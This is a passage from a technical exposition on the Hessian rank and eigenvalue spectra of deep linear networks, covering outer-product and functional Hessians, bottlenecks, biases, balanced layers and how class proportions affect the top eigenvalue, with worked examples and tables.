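A bottleneck makes the count easier to reduce, because H_o then reaches its full rank only if P itself has rank q, as Trager and colleagues show. In the 64–30–5–10 network, the count falls from 345 to 286 if W₃ drops from rank 5 to rank 4 and nothing else changes. Such a drop is unlikely in practice. If a singular value of W₃ is close to zero but not exactly zero, the count stays at 345 but some eigenvalues become very small.

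### Why the number of samples matters only through r

The formula does not contain N. More samples raise the count only if they raise r, the number of independent directions among the inputs. In a linear network the reason is simple. Once 64 independent inputs are in the training set, every further input is a combination of them, and its output is the same combination of their outputs. A weight change that leaves the first 64 outputs alone must leave the new one alone too. (With an activation function between the layers this argument no longer holds.)

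The table gives the predicted ranks for the two example networks, for samples that are independent until they fill all 64 dimensions.

| N | r | Bound NK | 64–30–20–10 | 64–30–5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 125 |
| 64 | 64 | 640 | 640 | 345 |
| 300 | 64 | 3,000 | 640 | 345 |
| 60,000 | 64 | 600,000 | 640 | 345 |

Without a bottleneck, the crude bound is exact up to N = 64. It becomes too high after that only because it keeps growing when additional samples no longer add new input directions. With a bottleneck, it is already too high at 20 samples.

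Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann tested how the rank depends on N using the tangent kernel matrix, which has the same rank as H_o but whose size grows with the dataset. They used 64-pixel images from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a single output. With one output, q = 1, so the predicted rank is 1·(r + 1 − 1) = r. The measured rank matched this prediction on all three datasets at every sample size tested. A kernel matrix for 300 such images has 300 eigenvalues, of which at most 64 are non-zero.

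Because q is fixed at 1, this test checks the role of r but hardly tests the rest of the formula. More demanding experiments varied the sample size, for a CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, or the width or depth. In every experiment, the counted Hessian ranks matched the formulas exactly. For a linear network, the choice among the three datasets affects the number of non-zero eigenvalues only through the number of independent directions their pixels span.

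## How many non-zero eigenvalues the functional Hessian and the loss Hessian have

The functional Hessian H_f adds curvature in many directions where H_o has none, so the loss Hessian H_L has more than the 640 non-zero eigenvalues counted so far. For linear networks under squared error, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann proved an upper bound on the rank of H_f. They also found a formula for the rank of H_L that matched the measured rank in every linear network they tested, but did not prove it.

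### Two ways to change a gradient

Since the Hessian describes how the gradient changes, the count starts from the gradient. Let

Ω = (1/N) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ,

which averages the product of each residual with each input. In the 64–30–20–10 network, Ω has 10 rows and 64 columns. The gradients for the three weight matrices are

∂ℒ/∂W₁ = W₂ᵀW₃ᵀΩ,

∂ℒ/∂W₂ = W₃ᵀΩW₁ᵀ,

∂ℒ/∂W₃ = ΩW₁ᵀW₂ᵀ.

A small change in the weights affects these expressions in two ways. It changes the outputs and therefore the residuals, which changes Ω by ΔP·Σ_xx. This is the contribution of H_o. It also changes the weight matrices that multiply Ω, which is the contribution of H_f. The table lists what H_f adds to each gradient when one layer changes.

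| Change in | Gradient of W₁ | Gradient of W₂ | Gradient of W₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0 | W₃ᵀΩΔW₁ᵀ | ΩΔW₁ᵀW₂ᵀ |
| W₂ | ΔW₂ᵀW₃ᵀΩ | 0 | ΩW₁ᵀΔW₂ᵀ |
| W₃ | W₂ᵀΔW₃ᵀΩ | ΔW₃ᵀΩW₁ᵀ | 0 |

The diagonal entries are zero because H_f is block-hollow in a linear network. Each row of the table describes one column block of H_f, which contains all the columns for one layer. The blocks have 1,920, 600 and 200 columns.

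H_f depends on the data only through Ω = PΣ_xx − Σ_yx, where Σ_yx is the average of yᵢxᵢᵀ. Unlike H_o, it therefore depends on the labels. Residuals affect H_f only if they are correlated with the inputs. Suppose the two-weight network from the first section, whose output at x = 1 is 2, has two training samples at x = 1 with targets 1 and 3. The residuals are 1 and −1, so Ω and H_f are both zero, even though the network fits neither sample. The same happens whenever a linear network reaches the least-squares solution, however noisy the targets are.

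The rank s of Ω is at most the smaller of r and K. At random initialization, s usually equals this upper bound, which is 10 in the example.

### Counting one layer at a time

The rank of a column block is the number of weights in the layer minus the number of independent changes that leave its whole row of the table at zero.

For W₁, both entries in the row are zero if the 10 × 30 matrix ΩΔW₁ᵀ is zero. Otherwise the entry W₃ᵀΩΔW₁ᵀ is non-zero, because the columns of W₃ᵀ are independent. Ω has 10 independent rows, so ΩΔW₁ᵀ can be any 10 × 30 matrix, and the block has rank 10 × 30 = 300. The remaining 1,620 independent changes to W₁ contribute nothing to H_f.

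For W₃, the entry ΔW₃ᵀΩW₁ᵀ is zero only if ΔW₃ is zero, because ΩW₁ᵀ has 10 independent rows. All 200 weights count.

The middle layer's row is zero when both ΔW₂ᵀW₃ᵀ = 0 and ΩW₁ᵀΔW₂ᵀ = 0. The first condition confines the rows of ΔW₂ᵀ to a space of dimension 20 − 10, and the second confines its columns to a space of dimension 30 − 10. As in the rank lemma for stacked matrices, the dimensions multiply, so the changes that have no effect form a space of dimension 10·20 = 200. The block therefore has rank 600 − 200 = 400.

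The same argument for a layer between two hidden layers of any width gives

M_{l−1}M_l − (M_{l−1} − q)(M_l − q) = qM_{l−1} + qM_l − q².

The first and last layers have ranks qM₁ + qs − q² and qM_{L−1} + qs − q². (If s is smaller than q, it takes the place of q in all three expressions.) The rank of a matrix is at most the sum of the ranks of its column blocks. Each hidden width appears twice in that sum, so with M hidden neurons in total,

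rank(H_f) ≤ 2qM + 2qs − Lq².

For the example this is 1,000 + 200 − 300 = 900, the same as 300 + 400 + 200.

With only two weight matrices, the bound is exact. A change in W₁ affects only the gradient with respect to W₂, and vice versa, so the two blocks have no non-zero rows in common. In deeper networks the blocks share non-zero rows, and some columns of one block could be combinations of columns of another, which would make the rank lower than the bound. At initialization, however, the rank Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann measured always equalled the bound. They suspect that a change of coordinates would make H_f block diagonal, which would explain the result, but they leave finding one as an open question.

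### The formula for the whole Hessian

Adding the bound for H_f to the rank of H_o gives

rank(H_L) ≤ 2qM + 2qs − Lq² + q(r + K − q).

In the example the right-hand side is 900 + 640 = 1,540. The measured ranks were always somewhat lower and fitted

rank(H_L) = 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K).

This gives 1,000 − 300 + 740 = 1,440 non-zero eigenvalues and 1,280 zeros. The upper bounds are theorems, but Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann say only that this equality "holds empirically" and list a proof among the open problems. The formula also assumes that s is at least q, which is true at random initialization but not once the residuals have disappeared.

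The loss Hessian has 800 fewer zero eigenvalues than H_o, because in 800 dimensions the outputs change only to second order, as they did along (1, −2) in the two-weight network.

### Where the missing hundred went

The bound exceeds the formula by q² = 100 because the column spaces of H_o and H_f overlap slightly. The column space of H_o is the set of all gradient changes that can result from multiplying H_o by a list of weight changes. It has 640 dimensions, and the column space of H_f has 900. If the two spaces shared only the zero vector, together they would span 1,540 dimensions.

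We can bound the number of dimensions that the column spaces of H_o and H_f share by looking at the gradient with respect to W₁. H_o changes this gradient by W₂ᵀW₃ᵀE, where E = ΔP·Σ_xx can be any 10 × 64 matrix. The first column of the table gives the change from H_f, and every non-zero entry in it has Ω as its last factor. The two changes can be equal only if E = ZΩ for some 10 × 10 matrix Z. Z has 100 entries, so the column spaces share at most 100 dimensions.

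With a bottleneck, the difference between the sum of the counts for H_o and H_f and the count for H_L is 2qs − q² instead. In the 64–30–5–10 network, q is 5 and s is 10, so H_o has 345 non-zero eigenvalues and the bound for H_f is 375. Their sum is 720, and the formula for H_L gives 645, which is 75 less.

An overlap of 100 dimensions out of 1,440 is small, and Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann conclude that treating the column spaces as separate is a fair approximation. This works for counting eigenvalues but doesn't help much with predicting their sizes, because two spaces can share no direction and still lie at a small angle to each other. The non-zero eigenvalues of H_L would be those of H_o and H_f combined only if the column spaces were perpendicular. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found that the spaces are nearly perpendicular in very wide networks, but that does not show the same for hidden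 layers of 30 and 20 neurons.

### The zeros as a narrower network

The number of zero eigenvalues has a simpler form than the rank. Write M₀ for the number of inputs and M_L for the number of outputs, and suppose that the inputs vary in every dimension, so that r = M₀. The network has Σ M_iM_{i+1} parameters, with i running from 0 to L − 1. In the sum Σ (M_i + M_{i+1}), every hidden width appears twice and the inputs and outputs once, so it equals 2M + r + K. Subtracting the rank from the number of parameters therefore gives

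Σ M_iM_{i+1} − q Σ (M_i + M_{i+1}) + Lq² = Σ (M_i − q)(M_{i+1} − q).

The right-hand side is the number of parameters in a network whose layers are all narrower by q. Taking 10 from every width of the 64–30–20–10 network leaves 54–20–10–0, which has

54·20 + 20·10 + 10·0 = 1,280

parameters. If some inputs are redundant, there are M₁(d − r) further zeros, from the weights in W₁ that never affect the training loss. One black pixel, for example, removes one direction from the inputs and takes the total to 1,290.

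Each term of the sum also counts the independent changes to one layer's weights that contribute nothing to H_f. The middle term, 200, counts the changes to W₂, which satisfy W₃ΔW₂ = 0. They leave P unchanged, so they contribute nothing to H_o either. For W₁, the corresponding conditions are W₃W₂ΔW₁ = 0 and ΩΔW₁ᵀ = 0. The first restricts the columns of ΔW₁ to 30 − 10 = 20 dimensions and the second restricts its rows to 64 − 10 = 54, which gives 20·54 = 1,080 independent changes. The last layer has no such changes.

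This proves half of the observed equality. The 1,280 directions have zero curvature and leave the gradient unchanged to first order, whatever the weights and the data are. If a weight matrix or Ω loses rank, the number of such directions can only increase. So rank(H_L) is at most 1,440, which is a tighter bound than 1,540. The argument also works for other widths, including networks with a bottleneck, where one applies the conditions at the narrowest layer. The other half, that there are no more zero eigenvalues, remains unproved.

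For some choices of weights and targets there are others. In the two-weight network all the widths are 1, so the formula gives 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 non-zero eigenvalues. With weights 1 and 2 and a target of y = 6, the residual is −4 and

H_L = [4 −2; −2 1],

whose eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The residual is far from zero and both weight matrices have full rank, yet the count is one too low. Among all possible targets, this happens only at y = 6 and at y = 2, where the network fits its sample exactly. A target drawn from a continuous distribution would hit either value with probability zero. Still, a theorem about rank(H_L) would have to exclude such coincidences, whereas the count for H_o needs only conditions on the ranks of the weights and inputs.

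### Sums of widths and products of widths

Adding a neuron to the example network adds 64 + 20 = 84 weights if it goes in the first hidden layer and 30 + 10 = 40 if it goes in the second. In both cases, the number of non-zero eigenvalues of H_L rises by 2q = 20.

Roughly, this is because all signals pass through a stage with only ten independent directions. For weights near the output, that stage is the output layer. For weights near the input, it is Ω, which has 64 columns but only ten independent rows. A new neuron therefore adds about ten non-zero eigenvalues from combinations of its incoming weights and ten from combinations of its outgoing weights, however many weights it has. The remaining combinations add eigenvalues of zero.

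The number of parameters grows with the products of neighbouring layers' widths, so the share of non-zero eigenvalues falls as the hidden layers get wider. The table gives the predicted counts at initialization for networks with 64 inputs and 10 outputs.

| Hidden widths | Parameters | H_o | H_f | H_L | Share non-zero in H_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 | 2,720 | 640 | 900 | 1,440 | 53% |
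| 60, 40 | 6,640 | 640 | 1,900 | 2,440 | 37% |
| 120, 80 | 18,080 | 640 | 3,900 | 4,440 | 25% |
| 300, 200 | 81,200 | 640 | 9,900 | 10,440 | 13% |

The rank of H_L grows only because the rank of H_f grows. For these networks the predicted rank of H_f is 20M − 100, which exceeds 640 when there are more than 37 hidden neurons. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann plotted the formulas for networks with 2,352 inputs and four weight matrices. Their plots also show H_o having the higher rank in narrow networks and H_f having the higher rank in wide ones.

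As layers are added, the share of non-zero eigenvalues approaches a fixed value instead of falling toward zero as it does with width, because each additional layer of width m adds m² parameters and 2qm − q² non-zero eigenvalues. In one of the paper's simulations, the network has 784 inputs, 100 outputs and hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, so each new layer adds a million weights and 190,000 non-zero eigenvalues. The share starts at 30% with one hidden layer and approaches 19% as the network gets deeper.

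They suggest reading the rank as the number of effective parameters. The idea comes from a measure due to Gull and MacKay,

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε),

in which λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and ε is the strength of a prior that pulls the weights toward fixed values. An eigenvalue much larger than ε counts as almost one parameter, and one much smaller counts as almost none. As ε goes to zero, the sum approaches the rank. But the measure assumes that the loss is close to a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative, and the count of 1,440 is for a network at random initialization. With any realistic ε, small eigenvalues would also count for less than large ones, while the rank counts them all equally. So 1,440 is better read as a limit on how many directions have curvature than as an estimate of how many parameters the network uses.

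### Adding biases

A bias acts like one more input to its layer, with a constant value of 1. The layer that receives 64 pixels then has 65 inputs, the next has 31 and the last has 21. The number of outputs from each layer stays the same. For networks without a bottleneck, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann found that the number of zeros follows the same pattern as before, with the extra input included:

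Σ (M_i + 1 − q′)(M_{i+1} − q′),

where q′ is the smallest of r + 1, K and the hidden widths. In the example q′ is 10, and the sum is 55·20 + 21·10 + 11·0 = 1,310. The network has 2,780 parameters with biases, so 1,470 eigenvalues are non-zero.

The equivalent formula for the rank is

rank(H_L) = 2q′M + q′(r + K) − Lq′² + Lq′.

When q′ = q, biases therefore add Lq non-zero eigenvalues. In the example, 60 biases add 30 non-zero eigenvalues, ten for each layer, and the share of non-zero eigenvalues stays at about 53%.

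With biases, H_f has 910 non-zero eigenvalues and H_o has 650. These add up to 1,560, which is 90 more than H_L has, so the overlap is a little smaller than it was without biases. The formulas used to count the non-zero eigenvalues of H_f and H_L with biases come from measurements, not proofs.

### How far the tests go

The evidence for the equality comes from Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann's exact computations for linear networks. They ran three kinds of test with squared error on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

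| Varied | Pixels per image | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 64 | 50, 20, 20 and 20 neurons |
| Width | 64 | two layers of equal width |
| Depth | 16 | layers of 25 neurons |

The tests of width and depth used 300 samples, enough for the sample covariance to have the same rank as the true one. The initial weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution. On CIFAR-10 the researchers repeated all three tests with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and again with orthogonal weight matrices. They also repeated the tests with biases. The measured rank matched the prediction exactly in every case.

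The network in the first test has 5,200 weights when it has ten outputs, and the formula predicts 2,440 non-zero eigenvalues once the images span all 64 dimensions. It predicts fewer when there are fewer independent images, because r is smaller and can also limit q and s. For the 64–30–20–10 network, it predicts 500 non-zero eigenvalues for five samples, 1,000 for twenty and 1,440 for 64 or more.

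Exact agreement at a few random starting points is strong evidence about almost all other weights for the same architecture and dataset. For a fixed dataset, every entry of H_L is a polynomial in the weights. If H_L has rank 1,440 for one choice of weights, then some 1,440 × 1,440 submatrix has a non-zero determinant there. That determinant is also a polynomial in the weights, so it is non-zero almost everywhere. A single measurement of 1,440 therefore shows that almost all weights give a rank of at least 1,440, provided that the smallest eigenvalues counted are clearly above the rounding error. The 1,280 single-layer directions rule out a higher rank. This establishes the rank for the architectures that somebody has measured, but not for all widths and depths.

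No general proof seems to have appeared since. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* comes closest. Its upper bounds include fully connected networks as a special case, and it describes the bounds as exact for one hidden layer. Other exact results avoid the difficulty because H_f is zero or nearly zero. *Depth, Not Data* counts the eigenvalues of the full Hessian only near the end of training. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) relies on a result by Mulayoff and Michaeli for global minima of linear networks. At those minima, the rank is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, whatever the depth. For the example network that is 64·10 = 640, which is the rank of H_o alone.

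## The sizes of the eigenvalues in linear networks

The rank formulas count the nonzero eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue of 13 and an eigenvalue of 0.001 each count as one. For linear networks under squared error, there are also formulas for the sizes of the eigenvalues, but most of them require conditions on the data and the weights that the rank formulas don't require.

### Equal and opposite eigenvalues in H_f

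With one hidden layer of M neurons, the gradients are W₂ᵀΩ for W₁ and ΩW₁ᵀ for W₂. H_f therefore turns the weight changes ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ into the gradient changes ΔW₂ᵀΩ and ΩΔW₁ᵀ. Its eigenvalues come from the singular values of Ω. Each singular value ω has an output direction u and an input direction v, both of length one, with Ωv = ωu and Ωᵀu = ωv. Take any vector a with one entry per hidden neuron and set

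ΔW₁ = avᵀ, ΔW₂ = uaᵀ.

The gradient changes are then auᵀΩ = ω·avᵀ and Ωvaᵀ = ω·uaᵀ. These are the original weight changes multiplied by ω, so ω is an eigenvalue. Flipping the sign of ΔW₂ gives the eigenvalue −ω. Since a can point in M independent directions, H_f has M copies of ω and M copies of −ω.

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann derive the same result from the characteristic polynomial. They also computed spectra on artificial five-dimensional data, using 15 hidden neurons and 3, 4 or 5 outputs. The non-zero eigenvalues of H_f formed a staircase of 6, 8 or 10 steps respectively, with 15 eigenvalues on each step.

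At initialization, H_f for a 64–20–10 network has 400 non-zero eigenvalues, and the ten singular values of Ω determine all of them. The weights affect these eigenvalues only through Ω. A wider hidden layer adds copies of each non-zero eigenvalue, but it raises the largest eigenvalue only if it raises the largest singular value of Ω. In deeper networks, other weight matrices multiply Ω, and the copies generally take different values.

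### Repeated eigenvalues in H_o

The factorization H_o = A_o(I_K ⊗ Σ_xx)A_oᵀ also gives access to the sizes. Moving the last factor to the front leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, so they are the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix

Σ_l (W_{>l}W_{>l}ᵀ) ⊗ (W_{<l}ᵀW_{<l}Σ_xx),

where W_{>l} is again the product of the matrices above layer l and W_{<l} the product of those below. For the 64–30–20–10 network this matrix is 640 × 640 instead of 2,720 × 2,720. It is exact for any inputs, but one usually still has to compute its eigenvalues numerically.

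Some of the non-zero eigenvalues can be calculated directly when the output layer is wider than the last hidden layer, as in the 64–30–5–10 network. Its outputs are W₃h, where h holds the five values of the last hidden layer. Changes to W₁ and W₂ affect only h, so they can move the outputs only within the five-dimensional space spanned by the columns of W₃. Only changes to W₃ can move the outputs in the five directions orthogonal to that space. In each of these directions, the network is a linear regression on h, so each contributes the same five eigenvalues, which are those of the average of hhᵀ. These five copies of five eigenvalues make up 25 of the network's 345 non-zero eigenvalues. In general, the number of copies is the number of outputs, K, minus the width of the last hidden layer.

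This result doesn't require the layers below the last to be linear. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann confirmed this with ReLU networks that had 20 outputs. With 2, 3 and 4 neurons in the last hidden layer, they found plateaus of 18, 17 and 16 equal eigenvalues. On MNIST images shrunk to 25 pixels, the eigenvalues in each plateau are still exactly equal, but the plateaus are harder to see in a plot because the other eigenvalues lie closer to them.

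### Whitened inputs and two layers

Whitening is a linear change of the input coordinates that turns Σ_xx into the identity matrix, so the inputs vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the singular values of the weight matrices determine every eigenvalue of H_o.

To see how, take an input direction v and an output direction u, and ask how strongly the weights can change the network's response along u to an input along v. In a two-layer network that response is uᵀW₂W₁v. Its gradient with respect to W₁ is (W₂ᵀu)vᵀ, with squared length |W₂ᵀu|², and its gradient with respect to W₂ is u(W₁v)ᵀ, with squared length |W₁v|². If v belongs to the singular value σ_i(W₁) and u to σ_j(W₂), the two squared lengths add up to

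λ_ij = σ_i²(W₁) + σ_j²(W₂).

With whitened inputs, H_o is the sum over all such pairs of the gradient's outer product with itself. Gradients of different pairs are perpendicular, so the nonzero eigenvalues of H_o are the gradients' squared lengths. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto prove this formula and show that when the inputs are not whitened, multiplying the squared lengths by the largest eigenvalue of Σ_xx gives upper bounds on the eigenvalues.

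Suppose that W₁ has singular values 2 and 1, and W₂ has 3 and 1. The eigenvalues are

4 + 9 = 13, 1 + 9 = 10, 4 + 1 = 5, 1 + 1 = 2.

In a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the remaining four of the eight eigenvalues are zero.

Without the blocks of H_o that pair W₁ with W₂, the largest eigenvalue would be the larger of the two squares, 9, instead of their sum, 13. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto believe that an earlier formula is wrong because it omits these blocks. They compared both formulas with the measured largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian in linear networks with 256 hidden neurons, trained on whitened MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The sum of squares became more accurate during training, as one would expect, since it gives the largest eigenvalue of H_o and the residuals that make H_L differ from H_o were shrinking.

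There is an even simpler expression for the total. Adding λ_ij over all d input directions and all K output directions gives

K·|W₁|² + d·|W₂|²,

where |W|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example this is 2·5 + 2·10 = 30, which equals 13 + 10 + 5 + 2. So if the weights shrink early in training and grow later, the sum of the eigenvalues does the same, and Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto found the two moving together on CIFAR-10, in a four-layer network as well as a two-layer one.

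### When residuals remain

The eigenvalues of H_L are harder to calculate because H_o and H_f have different eigenvectors, but they become manageable at critical points, where the gradient is zero. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) shows that, with whitened inputs, the full Hessian of a network with one hidden layer splits at these points into 2 × 2 blocks built from singular vectors, so its eigenvalues can be written explicitly.

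Consider a 2–2–2 network whose target is a matrix with singular values 3 and 2. Suppose the network has fitted only the part with singular value 3, so each layer has singular values √3 and 0, with matching directions. The gradient is zero even though the fit is incomplete, and Ω has one non-zero singular value, 2.

| Matrix | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| H_o | 6, 3, 3 |
| H_f | 2, 2, −2, −2 |
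| H_L | 6, 5, 2, 1, −2 |

H_f has no effect along the eigenvector of H_o with eigenvalue 6. One pair of eigenvalues of H_f, 2 and −2, has its eigenvectors in the plane where H_o has two eigenvalues of 3, so the eigenvalues of H_L in that plane are 5 and 1. H_o is zero along the eigenvectors of the other pair, so that pair appears unchanged in H_L. The eigenvector of its negative eigenvalue is the direction that leads out of the critical point. Moving in that direction changes the weights of both layers so that the unused part of the hidden layer begins to fit the missing part of the target.

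### Deep networks with balanced layers

For more than two layers, the singular values alone are not enough, because it matters how the directions of one layer line up with those of the next. The usual assumption is balance,

W_lW_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1},

for every pair of neighbouring layers. All layers then share the same non-zero singular values, and the output directions of each layer match the input directions of the next.

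The gradient argument for two layers carries over. A change in layer l reaches the output through L − l layers above it, each of which multiplies the change by σ_i, and receives its input through l − 1 layers below, each of which multiplies by σ_j. Adding the squared lengths over all layers gives

λ_ij = Σ_l σ_i^{2(L−l)}·σ_j^{2(l−1)}.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto write the eigenvalue for each ordered pair of singular values (σ_i, σ_j) as (σ_i^{2L} − σ_j^{2L})/(σ_i² − σ_j²), or as Lσ^{2(L−1)} when both equal σ, where L is the number of layers. With two layers, the eigenvalue is σ_i² + σ_j². With three layers and singular values 2 and 1, the eigenvalues are 48, 21, 21 and 3.

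The formula's non-zero eigenvalues exactly matched the computed ones in a five-layer network with 20 neurons in every layer, including the input and output layers. The shared singular values were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the targets were the network's own outputs, so H_f was zero. In four-layer networks trained on the whitened image datasets, the ten largest eigenvalues approached the predicted values as training progressed.

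Balance is a less artificial condition than it looks. Layers that start balanced stay balanced under gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, brings unbalanced layers closer to balance. So can steps that are too large. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, prove that if the learning rate is somewhat too high for the weights to settle, and the initial weights are small enough, the resulting oscillations reduce the imbalance. They also prove that, of all the weights that fit a target matrix exactly, balanced ones have the smallest top eigenvalue. If s₁ is the largest singular value of the target, that eigenvalue is

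L·s₁^{2−2/L}.

One experiment fits a three-layer network to a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The top eigenvalue at the balanced minimum, which is the flattest solution, is 3·10^{4/3}, or about 65. It exceeds the 2/η limit when the learning rate η is above about 0.031. For the same target, the top eigenvalue would be 20 with two layers and about 126 with four.

These formulas describe H_L only once H_f is small. *Depth, Not Data* bounds the largest eigenvalue of H_f in a balanced network by a multiple of the square root of the loss, so when the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, the bound falls by a factor of about 100.

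### How the share of the largest class matters

In classification with squared error, the target for each sample is usually a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The average of yyᵀ is then a diagonal matrix containing the proportion of samples in each class. If a linear network with whitened inputs fits every label exactly, these proportions are also the squared singular values of P. Putting the largest proportion, α, into the previous formula gives a top eigenvalue of

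L·α^{1−1/L}.

A linear network can rarely fit such labels exactly. When it computes the least-squares solution instead, this value is an upper bound, as Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto show.

| Share of the largest class | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2.38 | 4.36 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 3.70 | 7.30 |

With ten equal classes, adding layers barely changes the top eigenvalue at first, because the factor L rises while the power of α falls. When one class dominates, the eigenvalue grows almost in proportion to depth. Doubling every input multiplies the top eigenvalue of the balanced solution by 4^{1/L}, which is 2 for two layers and 1.41 for four.

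The formula from Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto does not include the number of samples, and their runs with 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 images agree with that. But when Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on small subsets of CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue stayed well below the 2/η limit with 100 or 200 images and reached it with more than 1,000. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict with earlier work and suggest that it comes from how the optimizer moves, which their formula leaves out. Another possible explanation is that a few hundred images contain fewer strong patterns to fit, in which case s₁ would differ between the subsets.

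### Raw inputs, unbalanced layers and tanh

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto tested which assumptions are necessary for the class-proportion result. They trained four-layer networks with hidden layers of 64 neurons, varied the share of one class, and then dropped each assumption separately.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs instead of whitened ones | No consistent relation between class share and top eigenvalue |
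| Standard random initialization instead of balanced layers | Top eigenvalue still rises with class share, as predicted |
| tanh instead of a linear network | Values differ somewhat, but the trend is the same |

Whitening is therefore the most important assumption and also the least realistic. Neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated, so a few directions contain most of the variation.

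For balanced networks with raw inputs there are still limits on the top eigenvalue. If c is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_xx and σ₁ the largest singular value of each layer, it lies between

c·σ₁^{2(L−1)} and L·c·σ₁^{2(L−1)}.

In two-layer networks built to compute the least-squares solution for real datasets, the top eigenvalue was at the upper limit with whitened inputs and close to the lower limit with the original inputs. A likely reason is that least squares assigns large weights to input directions with little variation, so the weights are seldom strongest in the direction where the data vary most. The two layers' contributions then peak in different directions, so their peaks don't add up.

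### A gap that comes from depth

*Depth, Not Data* proves that the non-zero eigenvalues form two groups, one about L times larger than the other, even when the inputs are whitened and the target's non-zero singular values are all equal. Researchers often attribute the gap between large and small eigenvalues to uneven data, but this result shows that a gap can occur without it.

For example, a linear network might have four layers, 64 inputs, 10 outputs and hidden layers of at least ten neurons. If all its layers are balanced, with ten singular values equal to 1 and any others equal to zero, P passes on ten of the 64 input directions and maps the other 54 to zero. There are 10·10 = 100 pairs of an output direction and one of the ten input directions that P passes on. Each has an eigenvalue of 4, because all four layers contribute 1. W₁ maps the other 54 input directions to zero, so changing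 the later layers doesn't affect the response to them. The 10·54 = 540 pairs with these input directions therefore have an eigenvalue of 1, which comes from W₁ alone.

The smaller group exists only because some input directions go unused. The theorem in the paper's main text assumes that the inputs vary in no more dimensions than there are outputs. If the inputs varied in ten dimensions instead of 64, all 100 non-zero eigenvalues would equal 4. The proof in the appendix counts all the input directions, which gives the 540 eigenvalues in the smaller group.

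In the paper's simulations, the average of the larger group was close to L times the average of the smaller group at every depth from two to seven layers. The same held with tanh after each layer. The groups remain separate even if a layer's non-zero singular values are unequal, as long as the largest is less than L^{1/(2(L−1))} times the smallest. This permitted ratio falls from 1.41 with two layers to 1.26 with four, although the paper describes the condition as easier to meet in deeper networks. That description is correct for the singular values of P, whose permitted ratio rises from 2 to 2.52.

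Uneven data can easily produce a larger gap than depth does, though a gap can appear without them. Suppose one class has half the samples and nine others share the rest equally. In a balanced four-layer network that fits the labels, the formula Lα^{1−1/L} gives 2.38 for the large class and 0.46 for each small one, a ratio of 5.2, compared with 4 from depth. A group of 100 large eigenvalues also doesn't look much like the spectrum of a trained ten-class classifier, which has about ten outliers.

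### Checking the counts

The rank formula q(r + K − q) gives 640 for 64 inputs and 10 outputs. The sizes agree with this formula as long as we include pairs in which only one singular value is zero. The table sorts the pairs for this network and for one that *Depth, Not Data* simulated, with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, three layers and four non-zero singular values.

| Singular values in the pair | Eigenvalue | 64 inputs, 10 outputs, L = 4 | 10 inputs, 16 outputs, L = 3 |
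|---|---|---|---|
| Both non-zero | L | 100 | 16 |
| Zero on the input side only | 1 | 540 | 24 |
| Zero on the output side only | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| Both zero | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Total non-zero | | 640 | 88 |

The simulation showed groups of 16 and 72 non-zero eigenvalues, where the 72 are the 24 and the 48 together.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto give a maximum of (smallest width)², which is 100 for the first network and covers only the top row. But their formula, (σ_i^{2L} − σ_j^{2L})/(σ_i² − σ_j²), also gives the missing eigenvalues, since it equals 1 when σ_i = 1 and σ_j = 0. Ghosh and colleagues include these pairs in their list of all the non-zero eigenvalues for square weight matrices.

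The same omission shows up in the total of the eigenvalues for the 2–1–2 network from the section on H_o, where each matrix has one non-zero singular value, √2. With whitened inputs, the total is K·|W₁|² + d·|W₂|² = 2·2 + 2·2 = 8, but their count allows only one eigenvalue, 2 + 2 = 4. The two omitted pairs, 2 + 0 and 0 + 2, supply the remaining 4.

The researchers' experiments could not have exposed the error. On the image datasets, they compared only the ten largest eigenvalues. They compared all the eigenvalues in one test, but every layer there had 20 neurons, so (smallest width)² and q(r + K − q) both equal 400.

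## What ReLU, ELU and tanh change

In a linear network, a small change in the weights alters the outputs on every sample through the same matrix ΔP. The formulas for the number and sizes of the eigenvalues depend on this shared matrix. With activation functions, the effect of a weight varies from sample to sample, so the formulas no longer hold exactly, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues can be several times larger. In the experiments so far, most of the additional eigenvalues are very small, and the linear formulas still roughly predict where the small ones begin.

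Those experiments used ReLU, tanh and ELU. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number z with e^z − 1.

### Where σ′ and σ″ enter

Consider a network with one hidden layer of M neurons and activation σ. Neuron i has incoming weights w_i, outgoing weights a_i and pre-activation z_i = w_iᵀx, the number that goes into σ. The output is

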